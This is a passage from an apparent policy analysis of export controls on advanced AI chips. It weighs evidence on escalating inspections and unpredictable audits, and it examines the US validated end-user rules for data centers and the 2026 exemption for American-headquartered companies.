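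Severe penalties can also discourage reporting. An operator that discovers that a rack is missing may hide the loss if reporting it would end its business. Heyes describes this problem in pollution control, where firms facing harsh fines for a breakdown may hide it and leave the equipment unrepaired. Penalties in a trusted tier should therefore be much harsher for concealment than for a promptly reported loss.

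### Laboratory tests

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a student chose whether to pay to comply with a rule or to violate it. The computer inspected members of the lenient group 20 percent of the time, fined the violators it caught 50 experimental dollars, and moved them to the strict group. In the strict group, it inspected students 50 percent of the time and fined violators 300 experimental dollars. A student who passed an inspection there had either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group. Each student made 61 choices, at several costs of complying. After every round, there was a 90 percent chance that the same sequence would continue.

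| Cost of complying | Chance of return after passing an inspection | Violation rate, lenient group | Violation rate, strict group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 17% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 86% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 89% | 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 93% | 64% |

The clearest evidence for Harrington's mechanism, in which the prospect of better treatment improves behavior, comes from the strict group when complying cost 200. The expected fine was only 150, so fines alone gave students no reason to comply. Students broke the rules in 37 percent of their choices when they had a good chance of returning to the lenient group, compared with 49 percent when the chance was poor.

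Students already in the lenient group had a violation rate between 73 and 93 percent, except when complying cost almost nothing. The model predicted this, because the group's low fine and rare inspections made cheating profitable even with the risk of demotion. The experiment therefore supports the claim that firms will work to regain a good status, but not the claim that firms with a good status can be left alone.

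An earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), *The Good, the Bad and the Regulator*, found much the same. According to Cason and Gangadharan, it used the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B" instead of "comply" and "violate". Under Harrington's rule, participants complied 12 percent of the time in the lenient group and 75 percent in the strict one. The researchers also tested a rule by Lana Friesen, under which regulators never inspect the lenient group but move firms out of it at random. Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. A chip agency could adapt Friesen's rule by randomly selecting a few trusted operators each year for a period of full scrutiny.

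The students shifted gradually from honesty to cheating as cheating became more profitable, and they made more mistakes when the two choices paid about the same. Cason and Gangadharan calculate that a firm with only a slight reason to comply would do so about half the time. A status worth $396 million in the invented case would therefore be a poor safeguard even though it satisfies the condition, and the status should be worth much more than the minimum.

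Cason and Gangadharan report that in another tax experiment, by Alm and colleagues in 1993, people complied less when getting caught led only to future audits, because they could cheat until they were caught and behave well afterward. Audits of earlier years gave them a stronger reason to be honest throughout. Pollution regulators can rarely audit earlier years, since last year's emissions are gone, but a chip agency that keeps old alerts can reopen all of them after one proven diversion.

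Rewards seem to need to be large to reduce cheating. Henderson's *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, a later online experiment, found that a small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishment. Small rewards did nothing or made cheating worse. This is another reason to doubt that giving an operator's alerts lower priority would by itself encourage honesty.

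These experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size, so they can't show how valuable trusted status must be to keep a real operator honest. At Purdue, 1,500 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the heaviest fine was 20 cents. Inspections never missed a violation, and nobody could forge records, hire a lawyer or go to prison. A large company might calculate its interests more carefully than a student does, which would bring its behavior closer to the model's predictions. But it also has managers who want to protect their own bonuses, and smugglers may offer them far more than $12.75, the students' median earnings. Still, when most students in a lenient group cheat because the rules make cheating profitable, there is little reason to expect a company to resist the same incentive.

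### Evidence from pollution enforcement

The best field evidence comes from the EPA, which labels serious or repeat offenders "high priority violators" and gives them more inspections and larger fines. The 2019 draft of a study by Blundell and colleagues describes a Texas oil refinery that received the label in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. When it had another small release the next year, its fine was twice what it would have been without the label. The refinery invested in pollution controls and returned to normal treatment in 2013.

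In the final version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) use data on inspections, fines and investment at American industrial plants to estimate what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. They estimate that damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep pollution at its current level. Both figures depend on the assumptions about how plants weigh costs in the economic model they fitted to the data.

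This evidence strongly supports escalating penalties, but its support for a trusted tier is weaker. The EPA's special category is for offenders, and plants in good standing still expect regular inspections. The draft study estimated that the label costs a plant, on average, the equivalent of a $10,900 fine per quarter, which is tiny compared with the sums in chip smuggling. Chips can also be shipped abroad before an inspector arrives, unlike a refinery's smokestack.

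### Inspections that operators can predict

Whether the threat keeps an operator honest depends partly on the chance of detection when the operator decides whether to cheat. An operator that knows the date of its next audit can treat that chance as almost zero for months. Rehman points out that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act need not be random.

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomized trial of predictable and unpredictable inspections, run with Chile's fisheries agency. Chile bans sales of hake, a threatened fish, every September. Inspectors visited street markets in 70 municipalities, some on a fixed schedule and others unpredictably, and researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy the fish. Visits on a fixed schedule were ineffective because vendors hid their hake or put it on ice and claimed to have bought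 it in August. Unpredictable visits greatly reduced sales.

More frequent visits made matters worse, because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of the paper, tracked vendors' tricks day by day and confirmed this. Heyes similarly argues from theory that frequent inspections encourage firms to invest in concealment, while thorough ones encourage them to be easier to inspect. Both results favor auditing trusted operators less often, provided that each audit is a surprise and much more thorough.

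Larger organizations also change their behavior when they know the monitoring schedule. The EPA lets many air monitors run only one day in six and publishes the dates. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used 13 years of satellite images to compare those days with the rest. Particle pollution near the monitors was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and more than 7 percent lower when a county was close to breaking the legal limit. The gap did not appear at sites with daily monitoring. Local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue public pollution warnings on monitored days, so some of the gaming seems to have come from public officials. A chip agency that relied on a host government to arrange audits would have to watch for similar gaming by that government's officials.

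Even unannounced visits can be predictable. Inspectors of American nursing homes, for example, rarely return soon after a visit. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found that the homes reduced their efforts after an inspection and increased them as the next approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern.

Ball and Knoepfle show in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* that predictable inspections are best when the work mainly produces breakthroughs, as research does, and random inspections are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Guarding chips is mainly a matter of preventing breakdowns, so random inspections suit it better.

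Purely random audits can leave some operators unchecked for years. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) discusses a recommendation to give every employee a 10 percent chance of a new background check each year. After ten years, about 349 of 1,000 employees would not have had one. An agency can fix this by auditing at random but also setting a maximum time between visits. The operator may then know when an audit is due, but it can never be sure that none is coming.

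Secrecy about dates is not enough if the tiers themselves are public, since people who face screening can learn which tier gets fewer checks.

### Employees, subsidiaries and tenants

The compliance condition describes a decision by the company, but employees can steal chips without the company's involvement. A technician who takes $500,000 to remove a few servers weighs the bribe against the risk of losing a job and going to prison, not against the $395 million that the employer might lose.

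The threat can still help indirectly, because it gives the company a reason to lock the loading dock and check its staff. But it may also give managers a reason to cover up a theft they discover. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) examines penalties on employees and officers as well as on the firm. Heyes explains that fining shareholders works only if they can control what employees do. It would make sense for a named executive at a trusted operator to certify the inventory and face personal penalties for a knowingly false statement.

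Large companies can also limit what they stand to lose. Heyes cites evidence that American corporations put environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets to keep lawsuits from reaching the parent's money. An operator could do the same with its riskiest data centers. If each subsidiary held its own trusted status, losing one would do the group little harm. The status should therefore belong to the whole corporate group, and a proven diversion at one site should count against all of the group's sites.

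If a colocation tenant diverts its own servers, the tenant keeps the profit but the operator risks losing its trusted status. The operator can pass some of that risk to the tenant through deposits and contract penalties. Without such terms, the threat of revocation does little to deter the tenant, and the operator may be punished despite having done nothing wrong.

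## The US validated end-user rules for data centers, 2024 to 2026

A trusted tier needs rules for what a company must prove to enter. BIS wrote such rules for data centers in October 2024 and January 2025, through its validated end-user (VEU) program. No data center seems to have gained VEU status, so the rules show what officials thought vetting should include but provide no evidence on whether vetted operators behave better than others.

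### What became of the program

BIS published the January 2025 version of the validated end-user rules as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The January 2025 version stayed in the regulations until BIS formally abolished it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

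The status of the October 2024 version is less clear. BIS had created it in a separate rule, so rescinding the January AI Diffusion Rule would not necessarily abolish it. But the January rule had rewritten section 748.15, which contained the October version. BIS could have undone the rewrite by restoring the October wording or by deleting data centers from the section.

The universal and national VEUs are gone. The October version may be gone too, but the evidence for that is thin. In an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) reports that BIS removed the data center framework from section 748.15. He also writes that BIS erased the program's "cap structure", which might mean only the limits added in January. BIS's own summary of the November rule mentions only the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed "most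 of" it. A BIS web page, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, labels the October text as current, but the page was last updated on November 1, 2024, so it doesn't show whether that text was still in force in 2026.

The October text made VEU status available in any country where advanced chips need a license, except those in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. In November 2026, BIS introduced a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US. If the October text survives, a Malaysian operator could apply for VEU status instead of seeking a license for each shipment. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027, so operators can still ask BIS what it intended.

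There is stronger evidence that BIS never approved a data center. In its press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS promised to name every approved data center in the regulations. As of May 2026, BIS listed only five companies, all under the older VEU program for companies in China and India: the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research, and an Indian subsidiary of GE. The January version let a company use its approval letter before BIS updated the list, but it is hard to see why an approved data center would have stayed off the list for more than a year.

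Applicants had little time in any case, because the October version was open for just over three months before BIS replaced it, and BIS gave up on the replacement four months later. Large projects went ahead under ordinary licenses instead, so the US government vetted data center operators license by license. By the end of the Biden administration, Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates, under licenses with cybersecurity and national security conditions, according to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence export thousands AI chips UAE*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, predicted in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that other big American cloud companies would follow. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 later announced its own approval, under a compliance framework that it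 had developed and said was approved under BIS guidelines.

### How an operator would have applied in October 2024

BIS set out the original program in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register. The program covered advanced chips and most other controlled equipment that a data center needed. Either the operator or an exporter wanting to supply it could apply. The government could also nominate a company, which could decline. BIS expected only ten applications.

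Applicants had to describe their company's structure and ownership, including subsidiaries, joint ventures and any relationships with governments or armed forces. They also had to disclose dealings with companies on US sanctions lists and export blacklists. They had to name their current and potential customers unless a law forbade it.

For each site, the applicant had to describe physical security, cybersecurity and employees' access to the building and its systems. It also had to estimate how much computing power each type of use would need and explain how it would investigate and report incidents. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a promise to follow the rules and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

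A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided on the application, according to BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*. It had 30 days from when all its members received a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. It considered the company's record of complying with export controls, its ability to prevent diversion and misuse, its relationships with other companies, and whether officials needed to visit the site before approval.

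Approval required a unanimous vote of the four departments, but removal required only a majority. A single department could therefore keep a doubtful company out but could not protect one that the other three wanted to expel. This is a good design for a trusted tier because it makes the threat of expulsion easier to carry out. A department that disagreed with a decision could appeal to a more senior committee, and such appeals might have delayed some expulsions.

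Reviewers would also consider whether the host government had assured the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. According to the Federal Register notice, a company interested in the status would need its national government to approach the Commerce and State Departments. A well-run operator could therefore fail because its government was slow or on bad terms with Washington, so lacking VEU status would have been weak evidence of dishonesty.

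If the committee approved, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. The conditions might require the company to keep out people working for blacklisted organizations, or to limit the computing power it supplied to countries of concern.

The company then had to report to BIS twice a year. Each report had to list the items received, with the date each arrived and who received it. It also had to describe how the data center was using its computing power, who its customers were and what they were using that power for. Between reports, the company had to tell BIS promptly about any important change to the information in its application. It could move chips within the country only to its own approved sites, and needed specific permission to send them abroad.

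The rule made the status subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part", and did not list offenses or set a timetable. This let officials match the penalty to the violation, but an operator tempted to cheat could not have known how likely it was to lose the status, and might have hoped for leniency.

In return, BIS offered easier and more predictable access to chips. Both the rule and the January version governed only permission to obtain chips. Neither version, nor the press release, contains a promise that officials would investigate anomalies at approved data centers later or less often.

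### Universal and national VEUs

In January 2025 BIS split the program in two, partly to allow for data centers where the operator, the owner of the chips and other parties are different companies, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). Under the new version, the owner of the chips had to apply. If a different company operated them, it needed its own VEU status. Any other parties had to provide signed certifications or written assurances.

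An alert tier should copy this. Otherwise, officials might vet a chip owner with an excellent record but never examine the company that controls shipments in and out of the data center.

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | United States or a listed close ally | Almost anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau |
| Data centers allowed | Anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau | One country per authorization |
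| Limit on computing power | A share of the company's own total | A fixed amount per company in each country |
| Customer lists for BIS | Not required | Required |
| Application must explain how the company can verify that chips have stayed in the country | No | Yes |

A universal VEU could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. For example, an American company with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could put the equivalent of 250,000 outside the group, but only 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance.

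BIS set the limit for a national VEU in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that can be summed over many chips. The limit for each company in each country was 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so these limits equal about 40,000 and 320,000 H100s.

These limits would have capped how much computing power was at risk in one place, for example if a host government seized a data center, but they would not have shown whether chips were missing. For national VEUs, the regulations BIS published did not count chips that dropped out through "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" toward the limit. A company near its limit therefore had an incentive to declare old chips lost to make room for new ones. Any government that adopts such a limit should treat an unusually high number of reported losses as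 a warning.

BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, Supplement No. 10 to the export rules, sets out the detailed standards for both kinds of VEU. A company and its affiliates could have no ties to military or intelligence users restricted by US export rules. They also had to report investments from Country Group D:5 or Macau, except for very small stakes in some publicly traded companies. The company had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in those places.

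The security standards required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed guards on patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Companies also had to protect the weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) of the most advanced AI models by storing them on dedicated devices and limiting how fast data could leave.

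Anyone with unescorted access to the data center had to pass a background check. The standards excluded people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a Country Group D:5 country, or for a blacklisted organization. Companies had a year, until January 15, 2026, to make the expensive changes needed to meet the cybersecurity and personnel standards.

Under the January version, universal VEUs no longer had to name their customers to BIS, and national VEUs no longer had to describe what each customer did with its computing power. BIS also gave up the right to demand anything beyond Supplement No. 10 before first granting universal status, so it could not, for example, have made approval depend on regular location checks.

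### What would help an official with an alert

The inventory requirement is the most relevant to an official who wants to know where an unresponsive chip is and whether the operator's explanation is true. Under Supplement No. 10, companies had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they had bought, moved and installed at each facility. They also had to account for chips that had failed and any they had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

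Such a report might reveal that a large part of a fleet had disappeared. It would be much less useful for a single alert, because the rules asked for quantities and types but did not mention serial numbers, so an official could not have looked up the silent chip. A theft just after one report would not have appeared in the figures for about six months, and the operator itself would have supplied those figures.

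A dishonest operator could easily have hidden a small theft among the real failures listed in each half-year report. A trusted-operator tier for alerts would need operators to provide inventories by serial number on request, with a manufacturer's receipt for each chip sent for repair.

Advance notice of moves would have been more useful for assessing alerts. A universal VEU had to tell BIS 60 days before using its authorization to transfer chips between countries. If a chip then responded from a new country, officials could check whether the company had given notice. A notice filed before an alert is much better evidence than an explanation written afterward. Without one, the company would need to explain the move even if the chip was safe. The requirement does not seem to cover chips sent abroad for repair, though.

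Only one requirement mentioned timed signals. The January version of Supplement No. 8, BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization*, required national applicants to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, "e.g. from the ping times to nearby secure servers". The supplement did not require them to run such checks after approval or to tell BIS when a chip failed one.

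Universal applicants did not have to answer this question. BIS thus required less evidence about location from the companies it trusted more, which is the closest the rules came to an alert discount. This affected what BIS would know about a fleet, but not how quickly officials would respond to an alert. A government that collected less location evidence from a trusted operator and also read that operator's alerts later would have two ways to miss a theft.

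Companies also had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, but this requirement appears in a paragraph about the security of shipments. For installed chips, Supplement No. 10 contained only a general requirement that companies notify BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. The 30-day deadline is also long, since a stolen server could reach China and be in use well before the report was due.

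On-site reviews could have supplied the best evidence. The October rule described them mainly as reviews of records, while Supplement No. 10 also required companies to cooperate with BIS audits of their facilities. But neither version set a minimum number of visits or a sample size, or called for visits to be unannounced, so a review might have consisted only of a scheduled check of certificates.

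Checks on ownership, finances and staff only help officials estimate, before any alert, how likely diversion is. They can't show where a chip is. Ownership checks are useful mainly against diversion directed by a company's owners or managers. Supplement No. 10 also made financial health part of the assessment, and the duty to report important changes should have helped officials notice a later decline, at least if the company reported it honestly.

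Staff screening addresses theft by employees, but the standards focused on links to China and other embargoed countries, so they would have done little to identify a technician who had large debts but no such links. The supplement's requirement for a program to detect insider threats was more promising.

Most of the cybersecurity standards have little to do with preventing or detecting the loss of chips. An operator could protect its networks and model weights perfectly while someone removed a rack from the building. However, the federal security standards behind FedRAMP include controls on equipment inventories and on hardware leaving a site. Supplement No. 10 also required measures to detect tampering, which could make it harder to extract the secret key that identifies a chip.

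### Was the status worth keeping?

Under the October rule, the threat of losing VEU status may have been too weak to deter diversion. A company that failed to get the status could still apply for ordinary licenses, and the rule did not bar a company that lost it from doing the same. The status would then have spared a company only the delay and uncertainty of applying for those licenses. Microsoft's success with ordinary licenses suggests that a large company could manage without VEU status.

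Supplement No. 10 made the threat more serious. BIS could revoke a company's status in one country or worldwide, and could also deny it export licenses. A company whose business depends on new chips might lose billions of dollars if it were denied licenses. Officials might be more willing to revoke a company's status in a single country, since that would be a smaller penalty.

A company could also lose the status through no fault of its own. National VEUs generally depended on an arrangement between their government and the United States, and BIS could revoke their status if either government ended it. BIS also abandoned the program's standards in May 2025, when a company could already have spent months rebuilding its data centers to meet them. The next time BIS offers such a status, companies may reasonably expect it to be temporary and value it less.

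### Complaints about the burden

Industry had reason to complain about the work involved. In *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, the law firm King & Spalding warned clients of "a considerable application process" and strict compliance requirements afterward. BIS applied its existing paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission to these applications. That estimate also covers many routine forms and is unrealistic for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan, a supply chain plan and a customer list.

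Gayed objects more to the limits than to the paperwork. He argues that they restricted American companies' use of their own computing power abroad, and that the wider AI Diffusion Rule pushed allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers. His article recommends looking at Nvidia's shares as an investment, so he is hardly neutral. However, allied governments did protest.

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration would have required no license for orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, which made up the overwhelming majority of orders. The burden of vetting would therefore have fallen mostly on large operators, which could best afford it. But a smuggler might have divided a large purchase among several small front companies, so an alert system would still have to watch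 small buyers, without treating them as dishonest just because they had never sought VEU status.

The argument for strict vetting is that an approved company could receive huge numbers of chips with no further license review. This argument is strong for deciding who may buy chips, because one mistaken approval could supply a military rival with tens of thousands of them. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said in the BIS press release that rigorous vetting would ensure "appropriate safeguards and security measures" for the country's most advanced technologies. One thorough review could also save a large operator from many separate license applications.

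The expense is a weaker reason to give an operator's alerts lower priority, because so much of it went toward preventing other harms. Protecting model weights is important, since a thief who copies them gains a valuable AI model without moving any chips. But an operator could spend heavily on this and still not know where a particular chip is. To rank alerts, BIS would learn more from serial-number inventories and surprise counts, which would probably cost an honest operator much less than rebuilding its data centers to meet FedRAMP High.

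## Exemptions for American cloud companies

BIS abandoned its vetting rules for data centers before anyone could find out whether they worked, and has since adopted a much simpler test of trust. Since November 19, 2026, sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has required a license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption's main condition is that someone reports the shipments to BIS.

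The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". This follows Executive Order 14434 and is only a change of label.

### How the five countries came to need licenses

BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

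Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The criticism is fair, although there was some public reason to worry about two of the five countries. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion". US officials were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of export violations, but neither case involves Brazil.

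BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Foreign operators therefore had no formal chance to object to the exclusion before it took effect.

According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In the release, the government also commits to promoting American technology around the world. The exclusion may therefore reflect commercial policy as well as a judgment about risk, so officials who rank alerts should not read it as BIS's estimate of how honest American companies are.

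### Which company has to be American

Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". Under US export rules, the ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party abroad that receives and finally uses them. In a data center, these may be different companies.

Suppose an American cloud company puts its own servers in a building in Johor, Malaysia, that a local company runs. The cloud company is both the consignee and the end user, so the chips need no license under the new requirement. But the local company's guards and technicians may control the loading dock, and nobody has to vet them. If an American company ran the building and a Malaysian tenant owned the servers, the tenant's chips would probably need a license, even though their guards would work for the American company.

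A headquarters test that applies to only the owner or only the operator leaves a gap, which matters most in colocation. The January 2025 validated end-user (VEU) rules addressed this by requiring both to have VEU status.

The exclusion also applies only to the license requirement for those five destinations. A separate part of the rule requires a license when a data center anywhere will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and American operators are not exempt from it.

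### What the monthly reports could show

The exporter, reexporter or transferor has to file the reports. Gayed, the newsletter author who objected to the old limits on data centers, says that the duty is in a new section of the export rules, 743.10, and that the reports are monthly. He describes December 1, 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle in one place and as the first deadline in another. Either way, the reports are too new to show how companies have behaved.

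The duty to report often falls on the seller. If a server maker in California ships machines to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, the server maker is the exporter and files the report. An operator that later loses chips can't quietly rewrite a report that someone else filed. This safeguard is missing when a cloud company exports its own servers.

In its summary of the rule, BIS refers only to "certain reporting requirements". What a report must contain makes a great difference to anyone trying to match it to an alert, as older duties in the same part of the export rules show. BIS's *Part 743*, in the version from March 2026, includes four very different kinds:

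- For some sensitive goods, exporters report the number of units, the classification and the country, twice a year.
- Chip factories that make advanced chips for certain designers report product names and quantities every quarter, along with a form on how they vetted the customer.
- Exporters of large batches of thermal imaging cameras to certain countries give the serial number of each camera that has one, with the name and address of the consignee or end user.
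- Exporters of high-performance computers to some countries give serial numbers and the end user's address by the end of the following month.

Only reports like the last two would help with an individual alert. With those, an official could look up the chip, learn who bought it and where it was supposed to go, and ask why it had stopped responding. If the exporter had listed only the servers' serial numbers, and not those of the eight or more chips inside each one, the official would also need the manufacturer's help.

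A report that lists only quantities could still reveal a large theft. Suppose sellers have reported 30,000 chips for an American company's sites in Malaysia, but the location system has received signals from only 24,000. Officials would know they needed an explanation for the other 6,000, although some might be in storage until a building is finished.

Monthly reports also create a delay. If BIS gave exporters until the end of the following month to file, as it does for high-performance computers, a chip exported on the first day of a month might not appear in the records for about two months. A new chip that went missing on its way to the data center could be in China by then.

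A more lasting problem is that the reports describe transactions, while an alert concerns where a chip is now. Under the export rules, an in-country transfer means a change in the end use or end user. A company that moves a rack between two of its own buildings in Johor has not made such a transfer, so it would presumably have nothing to report. The exclusion's reports would probably also not cover a chip sent from Malaysia to a repair shop in Taiwan, because Taiwan is not one of the five countries. After a year or two of ordinary moves, many of the addresses on file could be wrong.

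BIS could fix most of this by asking the operator for a current list of serial numbers and sites and comparing it with what the sellers reported. Because the operator and the sellers have different interests, falsifying both lists would be much harder than falsifying one.

### Trust by headquarters and trust by vetting

The universal VEU also had a headquarters test, but a company that passed it still had to apply and meet detailed standards. In the table, "none stated" means BIS does not mention the condition in its summary of the exclusion.

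| | Five-country exclusion | Universal VEU | Gulf data center licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | United States | United States or a listed close ally | No single rule |
| Official review before chips ship | No license review | At admission | With each license |
| Security standards for the site | None stated | Detailed, with a yearly outside assessment | Yes, but mostly unpublished |
| Reports to BIS | Monthly, according to Gayed | Twice a year | Yes, but contents unpublished |
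| List of customers | None stated | Not required | Not public |

A company that doesn't need a license doesn't fill in an application, so BIS loses its best opportunity to ask questions. In a January 2026 rule on chips for China, for example, BIS (2026) required applicants to list remote users who were based, or had parent companies, in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An American cloud company using the exclusion might have to give similar information in its monthly reports, but BIS would receive it after the chips had left.

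US officials have long treated the location of a company's headquarters as a reason for suspicion. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates. That requirement dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed it in May 2026.

The location of a company's headquarters is better evidence of risk than of safety. A Chinese parent company can cause a diversion with a single order to its subsidiary in Singapore to hand over chips. An American parent can order its subsidiary to keep them, but the order works only if the staff obey it and nobody steals the chips. Wrongly trusting a dishonest company may also result in lost chips, which is worse than making an honest company apply for a license unnecessarily.

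### The licenses for data centers in the Gulf

American companies are not exempt from the license requirement in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries belong to Country Group D:4, which covers countries of concern for missile technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the older license requirement for that group. Microsoft therefore needs a license to send chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi, but not to its data center in Malaysia.

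Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses issued that September allowed it to add the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips to those it already had in the Emirates. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorized two Gulf companies to buy chips themselves. G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

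A headquarters test would be hard to apply to some projects in the region because they involve companies from different countries. Under plans announced in May 2025, G42 is building Stargate UAE, a large data center in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

The Commerce Department said its approvals for G42 and Humain depended on strict security and reporting requirements, and that BIS would monitor compliance. It did not publish the requirements. G42 and Microsoft have described their licenses only in general terms, without saying how often anyone counts the chips or what happens when one stops responding.

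This secrecy is normal, since US law generally keeps license applications and related information confidential. Some of it is sensible, because details of a site's security would help smugglers. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the companies have complied. Neither the US government nor the companies appear to have published an audit, a chip count or a list of violations for any of these sites. The lack of reported diversions is only mildly reassuring, because a diversion could have gone unnoticed if nobody looked carefully.

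Licensing gives officials leverage that they lose under the exclusion. A company that is expanding in the Gulf will soon need another license, and officials can withhold it until the company explains what happened to the last batch of chips. This penalty is moderate enough that they might actually use it. Under the exclusion, an American company can keep expanding in Malaysia while ignoring BIS's questions about earlier shipments, as long as it files the required reports.

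### Why American companies have more to lose

The best argument for the exemption is that US courts can reach American companies. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, civil fines can be as high as twice the value of the transaction, and willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. A large cloud company has buildings, bank accounts and executives in the United States, so it can't avoid these penalties by closing an office.

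Suppose a company could make $20 million in profit by diverting $100 million worth of chips. The maximum fine would be $200 million. If the company expected to pay the maximum whenever officials caught it, a detection rate just over 10 percent would make diversion unprofitable. A small reseller with $1 million in assets could lose no more than that, so the same fine would barely deter it.

American cloud companies also depend on the US government for contracts and on Nvidia for chips. The profit from smuggling would be trivial compared with their revenue. It is hard to imagine the board of Microsoft or Google deciding to sell servers on the black market, and officials would learn little new about either company from a license application.

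But this argument supports testing an operator's assets and exposure to US law, and the location of its headquarters is a crude substitute for that test. BIS's summary mentions no minimum size, age or record of compliance, so on its face the exclusion covers an American company founded last month as well as Microsoft. A smuggler could set up such a company to buy chips for Malaysia, and the main obstacle would be the seller's own checks on its customers. A foreign operator with large assets in the United States might easily have more to lose than a new American company.

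The exclusion is also harder to withdraw than VEU status because it depends on where a company is headquartered, which BIS can't change. BIS has other powers, including orders that bar a company from taking part in US exports, but officials would be very unlikely to impose one on a large cloud provider. A credible threat would need a smaller penalty, such as a rule that one proven diversion ends the company's exclusion for a year in the country where it occurred.

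### What headquarters leaves out

The people who work at a data center in Johor have physical control of its servers, and the parent company's address is almost no guide to who they are. Some may be local employees, and others may work for contractors that repair the cooling, transport equipment or guard the doors.

In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells software for designing chips, would plead guilty to breaking export rules and pay more than $140 million. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had sold to a Chinese military university and hidden the customer's identity from colleagues, including compliance staff. The case supports both sides of the argument, because US courts could punish the company but the prospect of punishment had not stopped its employees abroad.

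Super Micro, the server maker linked to the men accused of showing inspectors replica servers, also has its headquarters in California.

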